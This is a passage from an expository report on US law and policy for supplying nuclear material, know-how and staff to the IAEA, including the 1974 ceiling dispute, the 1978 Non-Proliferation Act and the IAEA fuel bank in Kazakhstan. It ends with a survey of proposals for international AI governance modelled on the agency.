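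The third amendment, published by the IAEA, raised the term to 95 years and replaced the old physical-protection standard with the agency's newer recommendations. *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Third Amendment to the Agreement* (Obama, 2014) gives two main purposes for the agreement. The agreement allowed American exports of nuclear material and equipment to agency members for research reactors and, in certain cases, power reactors. It also let the United States send the agency small samples of nuclear material for safeguards and research. Nothing in Obama's message suggested a bank or a reduction in weapons stockpiles.

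The agreement does not permit transfers of secret nuclear data, sensitive facilities such as enrichment plants, or those facilities' most important components. It permits transfers of sensitive technology only if a particular supply agreement provides for them. If the agreement ends, its main controls continue to apply to what the United States has already supplied.

Obama submitted the amendment under section 123, with the required written finding on defence and security. Congress then had 30 days of continuous session to review it, followed by another 60. *Executive Agreements Database, Statement Concerning the Third Amendment to the Agreement* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2014) lists the legal authorities cited for the amendment as Article II of the Constitution (the president's powers), section 123, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The Senate did not have to consent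 to it as a treaty.

In March 2014 Representative Edward Royce introduced a resolution stating that Congress favoured the amendment. ProPublica (2014) shows no major action on the resolution after its referral to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The amendment took effect on 6 June, two months before the agreement would have expired. The IAEA lists no later change, so the agreement now runs until August 2054.

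## Know-how, equipment and staff

A state that received uranium through the IAEA also needed reactor designs, instruments and trained people. The United States supplied some of each, under different rules from those for uranium. It controlled uranium mainly by owning it, but controlled knowledge by restricting who could pass it on, even if a private company had produced it.

### Restricted Data and section 144

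American law has a category of secret nuclear information called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, it covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Information stays in the category until the government declassifies or removes it. Because the definition covers "all information", a company's own discovery about reactors could be secret from the start.

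Like the 1946 Act, the 1954 Act banned exchanges with other nations until effective international safeguards existed. But its section 141, printed in the U.S. Code under *The Public Health and Welfare*, exempted anything section 144 allowed.

Section 144 lets the president authorise the AEC, and now its successors, to share Restricted Data with another nation on six subjects:

- refining and treating uranium and other source material
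- developing reactors (since 1958, only civilian ones)
- producing special nuclear material
- health and safety
- industrial and other peaceful uses
- research and development on any of these

The exchange may not include data on designing or making atomic weapons. Like the supply of uranium, it requires a section 123 agreement, in which the recipient promises not to pass the data to unauthorised people. The list of permitted subjects is otherwise broad and includes "producing special nuclear material". That covers enrichment, so Congress allowed the president to share some of the most sensitive civilian technology.

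Later parts of section 144, codified in the U.S. Code, let the United States share more data with military allies. It may share data for defence planning and, since 1958, data on weapons themselves with a nation that has already made substantial progress in developing them. The ally must be contributing substantially to mutual defence. In 1994 Congress also allowed data sharing to verify treaties and account for weapons material.

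None of these provisions covers an international agency such as the IAEA. The only general route for sharing secret data with it was section 124, the "international atomic pool" clause, which extended sharing on the six civilian subjects to a group of nations. In the 1957 Participation Act, Congress specifically authorized the AEC to supply the agency with uranium but gave it no similar authority to share Restricted Data.

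The terms of the 1959 agreement suggest that neither side expected to exchange secrets. Section 123 required a guarantee for any Restricted Data, but in the text published by the IAEA, the agency's guarantees cover only material, equipment and facilities. Another article mentions information, including design drawings and specifications. Under that article, the agency or the receiving state is responsible for using the information, and the United States does not guarantee that the information is suitable for any particular purpose.

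### Declassification and the Geneva conference

Most American technical help to the agency used information that was no longer secret. Section 142 requires the AEC to decide from time to time which Restricted Data it can publish "without undue risk" to defence and security, and then to declassify it. If the data relates mainly to the military use of atomic weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the president settles any dispute.

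The main example is the Geneva conference of August 1955, for which governments declassified reactor data so that their scientists could present it. The first multilateral draft of the IAEA Statute dates from the same month, so negotiators were planning an agency to exchange nuclear information while much of that information was becoming public.

The AEC could publish civilian data more easily than share it secretly with one friendly government. It could publish on its own judgment of the risk, but a secret exchange required the president's approval and an agreement that contained guarantees and lay before Congress for a month. Publication, however, gave the data to every country, including the Soviet Union, without requiring any promise about military use.

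The difference is reasonable if the AEC published only harmless data, but reactors also produce plutonium, so reactor data was not entirely harmless. Under section 141 of the Act, the AEC also had the competing aim of encouraging the free exchange of ideas that scientific and industrial progress depends on.

### What members must tell the agency

Under Article VIII of the IAEA Statute, each member "should" make available whatever information it judges would be helpful to the agency, but "shall" make available all scientific information that results from the agency's assistance. The agency passes on what it receives and encourages members to exchange information among themselves.

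In practice, the binding duty fell mainly on countries that received help. Bechhoefer and Stein expected that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada would not apply for assistance in the foreseeable future. These four had the most to share and could decide for themselves what was helpful, while a country with one small research reactor from an agency project had to report its results.

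Bechhoefer and Stein thought a government could in theory give the agency classified data, because the Statute allowed the agency to extend its safeguards to information. They considered this unlikely because anything available to the agency would generally become available to all its members, including the Soviet Union. The agency could have avoided the problem only by withholding information from some members, which would have been hard to reconcile with its job of spreading knowledge.

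The Statute bars the agency's director general and staff from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. Switzerland proposed this rule at the 1956 conference, and delegates adopted it by 76 votes to none. The rule lets a company show an inspector its plant without giving its methods to competitors. But it does not bind member governments, so it would not stop one from using information that the agency had passed to it.

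### Equipment, laboratories and training

The United States made the agency its normal channel for equipment, which it never did for uranium. Senator Albert Gore, who chaired the congressional subcommittee on agreements for cooperation, described the change in a June 1965 speech, reprinted by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The United States had given $2.5 million of equipment directly to countries under 23 bilateral agreements. In 1962 it stopped giving equipment directly and began sending it through the agency, which by the time of his speech had passed on $556,000 of American equipment to 14 nations.

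This probably worked because the equipment was free, so countries that wanted it had to accept the channel the donor chose. Countries buying uranium could use the familiar bilateral route instead.

The gifts of equipment were small. For 1965 the AEC and the State Department approved about $55,000 of equipment for projects in eight countries, slightly more than the $50,000 of uranium that the AEC could give the agency each year. The foreign aid budget paid for the equipment. The largest item was a $12,000 medical scanning system for Taiwan. Brazil was to get a plant growth chamber and an instrument for recording temperature and humidity, and Uruguay a $2,500 radiation detector for finding uranium from a car. The United States contributed $26.2 million towards the agency's upkeep from 1957 to 1964.

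Bechhoefer and Stein thought the shortage of trained technicians and engineers might be the greatest obstacle to nuclear power worldwide. The American bilateral programme gives some support to this view. The United States had paid 20 nations $350,000 each towards research reactors, but Gore said that some developing countries ran their reactors only briefly before shutting them down, and that others did too little research to justify keeping them open. He blamed a lack of follow-up help from the AEC, and suspected that politics had too often decided who got a reactor.

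One remedy was to pair an American laboratory with a foreign one. From 1962, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory helped a nuclear centre near Istanbul plan and run its experiments. The AEC later arranged a similar partnership between Argonne National Laboratory and South Korea. Gore said these partnerships took very little money and working time, and thought the early results were good. However, they were arranged directly between countries rather than through the IAEA.

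The agency built up its own training more gradually. Delegates in 1956 rejected proposals for a world university of the atom and for agency scholarships because they wanted the Board to choose specific activities, but fellowships followed anyway. Eisenhower's *Annual Message to the Congress Transmitting Report on U.S. Participation*, which covers 1958, reports that the United States provided consultants, technical information, a "considerable number" of fellowships and money for the agency's own fellowship programme.

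Other members made facilities available for shared use. By 1965 the agency had set up a centre for theoretical physics in Trieste with the Italian government, and it had joint research projects at a reactor in Norway and a marine laboratory in Monaco.

The United States also let the agency practise inspecting American reactors. In 1962 it placed four under agency safeguards, partly to give the inspectors experience, and in 1964 it added the much larger Yankee power station in Massachusetts. By the following April, inspectors had visited Yankee three times, twice without warning. These visits taught the agency's staff how to inspect a large reactor without changing who owned or operated the plant.

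### Lending federal employees

The agency also needed experienced people, many of whom worked for governments. Section 6 of the Participation Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957, reduced the career risk for American officials who joined the agency.

A federal employee who joined the agency with their department's approval could keep federal pension and life insurance coverage for up to three years. To keep the pension coverage, the employee had to pay both the usual deductions and the government's contributions for that period. To return, the employee had to apply within three years of joining the agency and within 90 days of leaving it in good standing. The government then had 30 days to restore the employee to the old post or one of similar seniority, status and pay. Presidential appointees and elected officials could keep the same coverage but had no right to return to their posts.

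These employees worked for the agency, and the president's power to instruct American representatives on its board did not extend to them. The right to return belonged to the employee, and the Act gave the government no power to recall them, although the three-year limit gave them a good reason to come back.

The scheme left out many of the people with the most useful knowledge, because contractors ran national laboratories such as Brookhaven and Argonne and most of the scientists there were not federal employees. They would have had to negotiate leave with their own employers. The same gap would affect an AI body that wanted researchers from private companies. People who did move to the agency brought their experience and general skill, but the move did not free them to disclose Restricted Data.

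Gore's speech suggests that the agency still needed more specialists in 1965. He urged American scientists and engineers to work for it and warned that without highly trained staff, the agency could not keep the confidence that inspection depended on.

### How private know-how leaves the country

Companies owned much of the knowledge needed to build reactors, and much of it was not secret. Section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act controls this knowledge by regulating what people do. The current text in the U.S. Code bars anyone from directly or indirectly taking part in developing or producing special nuclear material outside the United States without authorisation. Reactors produce plutonium, so this rule can cover an engineer who helps build one abroad, even if the engineer exports no uranium or secret documents.

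Authorisation can come from a section 123 agreement that specifically allows the work, or from the energy secretary, who must first find that the work will not be "inimical to the interest of the United States". The State Department must agree, and the secretary must consult the Commerce and Defense departments and the nuclear regulator. In 1957 the AEC made this decision alone. Applicants often have to reveal commercial secrets, so the law requires officials to protect these as fully as it allows.

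The detailed rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR Part 810*, separate generally authorised work from work that needs specific approval. They cover unclassified technology and assistance, according to the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*. Most assistance to destinations listed in *Appendix A to Part 810* needs no individual approval, and the IAEA is on that list. A separate rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Generally authorized activities*, gives general authorisation to full-time IAEA employees, and to others working for the agency if the State Department or the Energy Department sponsors or approves their work.

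Congress controls transfers of nuclear know-how less directly than it controlled uranium for the IAEA. It sets no maximum amount, which would be hard to define for advice or designs. For certain countries, the energy secretary must report each year on the authorisations granted, and must normally notify Congress 14 days before approving a transfer of critical civilian technology. In 2024 Congress told the secretary to review the list of generally authorised destinations at least every five years.

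In Article IV of the 1959 agreement, the United States promised to let private companies export material, equipment and facilities, and perform services, for three kinds of customer: the agency, a member state for which the agency requested help, and a company or institution in that state taking part in an agency activity. Finland's purchase of a Triga reactor from an American manufacturer was an export of this kind.

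The promise was "subject to the applicable laws, regulations and license requirements of the United States", so the government could refuse a licence. No company had to sell anything. But Article IV let the United States offer the agency access to private expertise without first buying it or forcing its owners to hand it over.

### Which transfers could be undone

| Transfer | What the United States could still do | What the recipient kept |
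|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Rely on the agency to call for its return after a violation | Skills gained by using it |
| Federal employees | Take them back if they chose to return | What they had taught others |
| Fellowships and training | Stop paying for new places | What the students had learned |
| Work by private firms | Refuse permission for further work | Designs and advice already delivered |
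| Restricted Data shared with a government | Stop further exchanges | Data already received |
| Declassified data | Nothing | Everything published |

The Statute lets the agency call for the return of equipment as well as uranium, but this power does not mention information. American bilateral agreements from 1956 had a similar gap. If the two sides could not agree on how to adapt their agreement to the new agency, either could end it. The recipient then had to return its uranium and other nuclear materials, but the clause did not require it to return technical data.

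Current American law allows officials to restore weapons-design data to the Restricted Data category if they had moved it to another secret category, so that it never became public. Section 142 has no equivalent procedure for data that the AEC has published.

A supplier of know-how can set conditions before sharing it and can refuse to share more, but it cannot take back what the recipient has learned. It therefore has a reason to release information in stages, as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed in 1946, and to share the most dangerous information last.

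## Later limits set by Congress and the fuel bank the IAEA owns

Congress amended section 54, the clause that lets the government supply the agency with uranium, four times between 1961 and 1978. The early changes were minor. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Foreign distribution of special nuclear material*, in 1961 Congress added 500 grams of uranium-233, another isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and 3 kilograms of plutonium to what the government could supply. In 1964 it let the AEC agree to buy back unused material and to buy special nuclear material that foreign reactors produced from American fuel. The 1974 amendment mattered more because two countries wanted far more uranium through the agency than the law allowed.

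### Power reactors and the 5,070-kilogram ceiling

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Omnibus Legislation* (1974) records a hearing on 30 April 1974 at which the AEC asked Congress to abolish the 5,070-kilogram ceiling on the supply of uranium-235. John Erlewine, the AEC's general manager, testified that earlier requests had been mainly for research reactors and had fitted within the ceiling. Mexico and Yugoslavia now wanted fuel for power stations. Each of two Mexican reactors would need about 12,200 kilograms over its working life, and a Yugoslav reactor about 12,400. The total of 36,800 kilograms was more than seven times the ceiling.

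Both countries preferred working through the agency to a bilateral agreement with the United States. AEC officials explained that Mexico feared a bilateral deal with one power might oblige it to make similar deals with others. Senator Joseph Montoya, who chaired the hearing, complained that the United States would be delivering its product to "an international broker". Abraham Friedman of the AEC replied that the United States was negotiating directly with Mexico and would sign the contract with Mexico. The agency would carry out the inspections, and its 1959 agreement with the United States would provide the legal basis for the sale. The agency had played a larger role for Finland in 1960, when it bought the fuel and resold it.

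Erlewine argued that Congress had set the ceiling when the agency was new and nobody knew how cooperation would develop, and that seventeen years of responsible projects had removed the need for special caution. Bilateral agreements did not require an Act of Congress for each increase. The AEC now made firm promises only in supply contracts, which it kept within the capacity of its plants.

American officials also made a commercial argument against the ceiling. When Mexico asked the agency to find a supplier, the United States, the Soviet Union and France all made offers. Dwight Porter, the deputy American representative to the agency, said that neither competitor had a legal ceiling and that one of them would get the business if Congress kept the American one. Gerald Tape, the American representative, added that a utility needs fuel for decades and would hesitate to rely on a supplier that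 needed a future Congress to raise a limit.

The AEC did not want to put a new ceiling in its agreement with the agency either. Article IX of the IAEA Statute requires a member to deliver "without delay" material it has made available, but the AEC required customers to commit eight years ahead. Erlewine feared that the two rules might seem inconsistent. A ceiling could be read as a pledge of material that the agency was entitled to demand at once.

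### Scarce capacity

By 1974, foreign customers usually supplied their own natural uranium, and American plants enriched it for a fee. The ceiling therefore limited time in enrichment plants more than it limited uranium, so the 1974 dispute is a closer parallel to sharing computing time than the 1957 debate is.

The US enrichment plants were nearly fully booked. Congressman Chet Holifield, who had previously supported the agency, objected to "giving away the last bucket of water we have" before the country had built more capacity. Enrichment used a lot of electricity, and the Arab oil embargo had just made energy expensive, but the AEC sold enrichment services at close to cost. Holifield thought the United States was in effect exporting scarce power for little profit.

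Congressman Craig Hosmer, who had been sceptical of the agency in 1962, now defended the sales. He argued that refusing the three contracts, which would use about 0.7 percent of American capacity, would save very little while direct sales to other countries continued. His point was sound, but it was an argument for a general export policy, which the AEC did not yet have. Erlewine expected most countries to keep buying directly.

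Montoya was concerned about control because existing law required the AEC to tell Congress its plans in advance, and he thought that under the proposal it would only report afterward. Erlewine offered to inform the committee before negotiating contracts, but the bill did not require this.

### The sixty-day procedure

The committee refused to abolish the ceiling. Its report, reproduced in the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 3669* (1974), expected existing enrichment capacity to be fully committed within days and said it would be unwise to give up so much control over what was left. The committee kept the authorised amounts but gave the AEC a way to exceed them without a new Act. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-377* (1974) sets out the procedure:

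1. The AEC proposes an amount and a period of supply for the agency, or for any other group of nations, and submits them to Congress.
2. The proposal waits for 60 days while Congress is in session.
3. Within the first 30 days, the Joint Committee reports its views and drafts a concurrent resolution for or against.
4. If both houses pass a resolution against the proposal within the 60 days, it fails. Otherwise the AEC may put it into effect.

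A concurrent resolution needs a majority in each house but does not go to the president, so the president cannot veto it. The 1957 law had required Congress to act before the AEC could exceed the ceiling, but now the AEC could go ahead unless Congress stopped it. The committee said it did not mean to delay fuel for other countries, and it advised the AEC to plan about two years ahead to avoid repeated requests for increases.

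The same bill introduced the mistaken June 1960 date into the matching clause of section 54. In a letter of 8 August 1974, the AEC pointed out this and three other typographical errors. The bill became law nine days later with the wrong date still in it.

### The disapproval clause after *INS v. Chadha*

The Justice Department had told the White House that the disapproval clause was unconstitutional. Its letter is in the Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3669* (1974), a file prepared for President Gerald Ford. Article I of the Constitution requires bills and resolutions that need both houses' agreement to go to the president for approval or veto. The department argued that Congress could not avoid this rule by reserving the power to overrule the executive by resolution. The budget office shared the concern but recommended signing the bill. It thought Congress had good reason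 to want a review, though it called the form "unfortunate". It also noted that the law already had a similar clause for military nuclear agreements.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that let one house of Congress cancel an immigration decision by resolution. The Court held that an action with the force of law must pass both houses and go to the president. The Justice Department had taken the same view nine years earlier.

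The case did not concern section 54, but its reasoning applies to a resolution that both houses pass but do not send to the president. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin 2014), a guide written for Congress, calls the same device in the export clauses of the Atomic Energy Act arguably unconstitutional and says that using it could invite a legal challenge. Congress could instead pass a bill or a joint resolution of disapproval. The president could veto either one, so stopping a transfer the president supported would require two-thirds of each house.

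It is less clear what would happen to the AEC's power to set amounts, which the Energy Department has inherited. A court might remove only the disapproval clause, leaving officials free to set any amount after a 60-day wait. Or it might decide that Congress would never have granted the power without a way to block its use, and strike down both the power and the clause. Any increase would then need an Act of Congress, as it did before 1974. The history favours the second outcome, because the committee had considered a version without formal control and rejected it.

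Congress has changed the matching clause in section 123. Kerr and Nikitin explain that Congress can now block an ordinary agreement for cooperation only by a joint resolution that becomes law. Section 54 still provides for a concurrent resolution.

### The 1978 Act

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, three months before Ford signed the amendment. Congress responded with a broader law, U.S. Congress' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* (1978), which made agreements for cooperation much stricter. The 1957 version of section 123 had mainly required promises about safeguards, military use and onward transfer. For states without nuclear weapons, Kerr and Nikitin list further conditions that now apply:

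- The state must accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those that use no American material.
- Safeguards on what the United States supplies must continue indefinitely.
- The United States can demand its material and equipment back, along with any plutonium made from them, if the state explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement.
- The state needs American consent before it enriches or reprocesses the material, or passes it to anyone else.
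- The United States must approve in advance where the state stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
- The state must protect the material against theft and sabotage.

The president can waive a condition that would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or endanger defence and security. If the president does so, Congress must approve the agreement by joint resolution, whereas an agreement without a waiver can take effect if Congress does not act.

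The Act also limited what the government could send abroad on its own authority. In 1960 the AEC had itself released Finland's fuel and authorised its export. Since 1978, the Energy Department has needed an export licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent regulator, for nearly all such transfers. The exceptions are laboratory samples, medical devices and instruments, and emergencies in which time is critical. Under these exceptions, no recipient may get more than 500 grams a year of uranium-235, uranium-233 or plutonium. The Energy Department must also obtain the State Department's agreement, consult other agencies and find that the transfer meets the export criteria.

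Finland's 1960 order was about five times this limit. Its two later orders were below the limit but would probably also need a licence today because they were ordinary reactor fuel.

If the regulator finds that an export fails the criteria, the president can still authorise it by executive order. The order must go before Congress for 60 days, during which Congress may object by concurrent resolution. Kerr and Nikitin raise the *Chadha* problem about this clause.

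### What remains of the 1957 authority

Section 54 still authorises the original 5,000 kilograms, the matching amount and the small additions of 1961. An unofficial copy of the U.S. Code's *Foreign distribution of special nuclear material*, checked for updates in May 2026, still includes distribution to the agency in its heading. The minimum price and the $50,000 yearly gift also remain, and Congress has never adjusted the gift for inflation.

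This authority is now only one of several permissions a transfer needs. The agreement with the agency, which runs until 2054, must be in force. The amount must be within the ceiling or go through the 60-day procedure. The parties need a contract for each project, and all but the smallest shipments need an export licence. In 1957 Congress mainly controlled the total the agency could receive, but under the 1978 Act officials examine individual shipments, however much of the total remains.

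The agency route is useful in practice mainly because it lets the United States legally supply countries with which it has no bilateral agreement. Kerr and Nikitin report that the US agreement with Colombia had expired, that there were no plans to renew or replace it, and that future cooperation would take place under the IAEA agreement. They also mention research reactor fuel for Mexico. These transfers are small, but without the agency each country would need its own agreement, with the conditions and congressional review that section 123 requires.

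### The fuel authority that Congress asked for

The 1978 Act also urged the president to negotiate the creation of an international nuclear fuel authority, which would have gone well beyond the 1957 arrangement. The authority would provide fuel services and allocate agreed amounts of fuel on reasonable terms. Congress also wanted international storage for used fuel, a way to compensate countries for the energy left in it, and penalties for breaking the rules.

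The president had six months to propose an interim stockpile of low-enriched uranium for use until the authority existed, and was to seek contributions from other suppliers. The proposal was to include an American contribution of up to enough fuel to generate 100,000 megawatt-years of electricity. Based on the AEC's 1974 estimates for the Mexican reactors, generating that much would take at least 60,000 kilograms of uranium-235, twelve times the amount Congress had authorised for the IAEA in 1957.

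To receive fuel, a state without nuclear weapons would have to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, build no new enrichment or reprocessing plants under its own control, and put any existing plants under international management and inspection. The Baruch Plan would have required something similar of every country, including the United States. The 1978 version offered guaranteed fuel to states that gave up these plants but did not require the nuclear powers to give up theirs.

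Congress kept control of both parts of the plan. The stockpile proposals had to go into a yearly authorisation Act, and any binding undertaking other than a treaty needed approval by concurrent resolution.

No such authority came into being. More than thirty years later, NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank* described the agency's planned reserve as the first international bank of low-enriched uranium outside the control of any one country. In the meantime, a 2007 U.S. House committee report on a bill for voluntary contributions to an IAEA fuel bank still cited the Baruch Plan in the opening finding.

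### How the agency came to own a stock

The fuel bank began in 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) offered the agency $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. According to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Alters Bush's Fuel Cycle Plans*, the offer required member states to contribute another $100 million within two years and the agency to take the steps needed to set up the bank. Governments could also meet the funding requirement with fuel of equal value, according to World Nuclear News' *Funding complete for fuel bank concept* (2009).

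Congress provided $50 million in a spending law that President George W. Bush signed on 26 December 2007. Two days later the United States committed $49.54 million. The table takes its amounts from NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank Donors* and its dates from NTI's fact sheet.

| Donor | Pledge | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NTI | $50 million | 2006 |
| United States | $49.54 million | December 2007 |
| Norway | $5 million | February 2008 |
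| United Arab Emirates | $10 million | August 2008 |
| European Union | Up to €24.4 million | December 2008 |
| Kuwait | $10 million | March 2009 |
| Kazakhstan | $400,000, and the site | Not listed |

Kuwait's pledge brought the governments' total past $100 million. The two-year deadline had passed by then, but NTI's gift took effect anyway. Congress had promised in 1957 to match whatever other governments contributed, whereas for the fuel bank NTI, a private donor, set the terms and the United States provided nearly half of the matching sum.

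The United States contributed money rather than uranium, so most of the law described above did not apply, including the ceiling in section 54, the section 123 agreement and the export licence. Congress only had to vote the funds. It had some influence over their purpose, since they were meant to help countries that had chosen to rely on foreign fuel and so did not need their own enrichment plants. But the legislators who drafted the policy guidance admitted that they still had to work out which countries should have access to a bank paid for with American money.

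The agency's Board of Governors decided in 2010 to establish the bank. It later approved a host agreement with Kazakhstan and a transit agreement with Russia, according to the IAEA. In August 2017, Kazakhstan opened the storage building at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the east of the country.

In 2018 the agency signed contracts with two uranium suppliers. *Fully Stocked and Operational*, an article Jawerth wrote for the agency, calls this its largest single purchase up to that time. The French company Orano sent 32 cylinders by truck, ship and train, and they arrived on 17 October 2019 after more than four weeks. On 10 December Kazatomprom, the Kazakh state uranium company, supplied another 28 cylinders of uranium that a plant in Russia had enriched. The American government therefore supplied none of the stock, although it had paid for about a third of the project.

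The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. That is enough to fill the core of one large power reactor, or to refuel it three times. Uranium makes up about two-thirds of the compound's weight, so at 3 to 5 percent enrichment the stock contains between 1,800 and 3,000 kilograms of uranium-235. This is less than the United States pledged in 1959, but the agency owns all of it and does not have to ask a member to deliver it.

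The IAEA owns the uranium but still depends on other parties to store and move it. Kazakhstan is responsible for safety and security at the site, and the plant prepares the cylinders for shipment. Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so the agency also needed transit agreements with Russia and China before it could be confident of moving the uranium in or out.

### Who can draw on the bank

The bank is a last resort for member states whose fuel supply has failed. On a page about the use of the stock, the IAEA gives five conditions for a release:

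- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant.
- The state cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or by any other means.
- The agency's latest safeguards report found that the state had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
- The Board is not considering any safeguards problem in that state.
- The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the uranium.

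The director general decides whether a request meets these conditions and keeps the Board informed. The Board approved the conditions in advance, so a release does not need a new vote by governments that might have caused the disruption. Before the uranium leaves, the requesting state pays the full cost of replacing the stock. It may use the uranium only to make power reactor fuel, and may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on unless the agency agrees.

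A state does not have to give up enrichment to qualify for fuel from the IAEA's bank. In 1978 Congress had set that condition for states that would use a proposed fuel authority, but NTI and the IAEA wanted participating countries to remain free to choose. This makes the guarantee easier for governments to accept, but it also gives them less reason to avoid building enrichment plants. The bank's effect on their decisions is hard to measure, because a country that dropped its plans for a plant due to the bank looks the same as one that never had any.

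As far as public reports show, the release procedure has never been tested in a real emergency. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* quotes the plant's operator as saying that no state had requested uranium from the reserve since it opened. This does not by itself mean the bank has failed, because it must avoid distorting the market and a reserve for exceptional cases should rarely be needed.

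### The American reserve and other guarantees

The United States also has a stock, the American Assured Fuel Supply, which it set up in 2005 under an earlier name. The Arms Control Association describes it as 17 tons of low-enriched uranium worth more than $500 million. That value is too high for that weight, because the agency's much larger stock cost less than $150 million. The 17 tons were probably highly enriched uranium that the government planned to dilute into a much larger amount of reactor fuel.

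At first, only countries that did without enrichment and reprocessing could use the American reserve. In December 2007, in the same law that funded the IAEA's fuel bank, Congress also opened the reserve to American companies facing a supply disruption, so foreign buyers might have to compete with domestic ones in a shortage. The US government would also decide whether to release the fuel, and American export law would apply, so the reserve would do little to reassure a country worried about losing its American supply for political reasons.

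Two other governments offer guarantees with the agency's approval. The IAEA lists them alongside its own bank and the American reserve.

| Guarantee | Who controls the supply | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | IAEA | Low-enriched uranium that the agency owns |
| Angarsk reserve, Russia | Russia | A guaranteed stock of low-enriched uranium |
| British guarantee | Britain | A promise not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts |
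| American Assured Fuel Supply | United States | Low-enriched uranium for eligible countries and American firms |

Only the first gives the agency title to a stock. The other three leave control with a government, as the 1959 pledge did.

### Iran's enriched uranium

In May 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, was open to taking Iran's uranium if Iran and the United States reached a deal (Dawn, *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran's uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT*, 2026). Some of that uranium is enriched close to weapons grade. The Times of Central Asia cited the fuel bank as evidence that Kazakhstan already had a working relationship with the agency that such a plan could build on.

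The bank's rules provide for low-enriched fuel that the agency bought for other states to use, so they would not cover the Iranian material, which is highly enriched and would be stored to keep it out of Iran's hands. Kazakhstan's offer to host the stock did not settle who would own it. Iran could keep title while the uranium was abroad, or transfer it to Kazakhstan or the agency. A deal would have to specify which, and whether Iran could ever ask for the uranium back.

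## Proposals to pool AI that draw on the nuclear example

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" are usually thinking of the agency's inspections and rarely of its role in supplying uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those works proposed copying the IAEA's roles in promoting safe use, setting standards, doing technical research, running safeguards and helping states cooperate, but not its role in supplying material.

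A smaller group of proposals goes further. Under some, states would get chips or access to models in return for accepting safety rules. Under others, a single international developer would build and own the most advanced systems.

### Inspection and standards

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025, written in 2024) describes an inspection agency called the International AI Agency. It would set standards for the largest training runs, the long computations that produce new models. It would also check compliance and help spread the benefits of AI, copying the IAEA's double task of promotion and control. The agency would receive mostly information, such as test results and reports on how data centres are used, while chips and models would stay with their owners. Auditors might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips to check for undeclared training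 runs without learning what the chips were computing.

Later proposals rely more on hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses as its model the IAEA's overlapping system of site inspections, cameras, environmental samples, satellite images and nuclear material accounting. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a multilateral body that would certify compliance through checks built into the chips and carry out audits when someone disputed the result. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the international proposals depend on chip-level metering and cryptographic proofs that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on.

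In 2026 AI companies also took up the idea of an international body. In February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a summit in New Delhi that an organisation similar to the IAEA could coordinate regulation (The Standard's *OpenAIs Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*). In May another OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). AI executives then asked G7 leaders to share some oversight with them through a common framework for standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the leaders to agree, provided that governments and civil society helped write the standards.

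The United Nations has so far set up a scientific panel of 40 experts (UN India, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). At the UN in September, world leaders called for pacing, coordination and capacity-building. Aguirre welcomed the calls but wanted practical solutions (*Statement*, Future of Life Institute, 2026). Neither the panel nor the calls commit any government to handing over chips or models.

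### Access in return for safety commitments

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), which opens with the "Atoms for Peace" speech, is the proposal closest to Eisenhower's offer. Member states would make three commitments: to regulate their own advanced AI, to share its benefits, and to keep states outside the agreement from undercutting the first two. The United States and its allies could enforce these commitments because they control the supply of advanced chips and could cut off states that broke the rules.

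A recipient could choose among benefits including cheap access to finished models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, support for building its own expertise, and cash. O'Keefe would require the states that gain most from AI to contribute, whereas the IAEA Statute left every member free to offer nothing. His plan is vaguer than the nuclear one, because he does not specify who would run the sharing programmes or how much anyone would owe. His central organisation would issue standards and check compliance, but he gives it no stock of AI assets.

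Belfield proposes a stricter exchange, a Secure Chips Agreement, in which participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that did not meet his agency's standards. He models the agreement on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states may export nuclear material only to recipients that accept IAEA safeguards. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the rules for long. The chips would be sold in the ordinary way, and the agency would never own them.

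The US government briefly had a unilateral version of such a system. In January 2025 it issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, while countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained excluded. For the large middle group, the rule regulated the sale of advanced chips and the storage of advanced model weights. It set conditions for access but did not create an international body or guarantee any country a supply of chips. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration planned to repeal the rule and replace it with something simpler.

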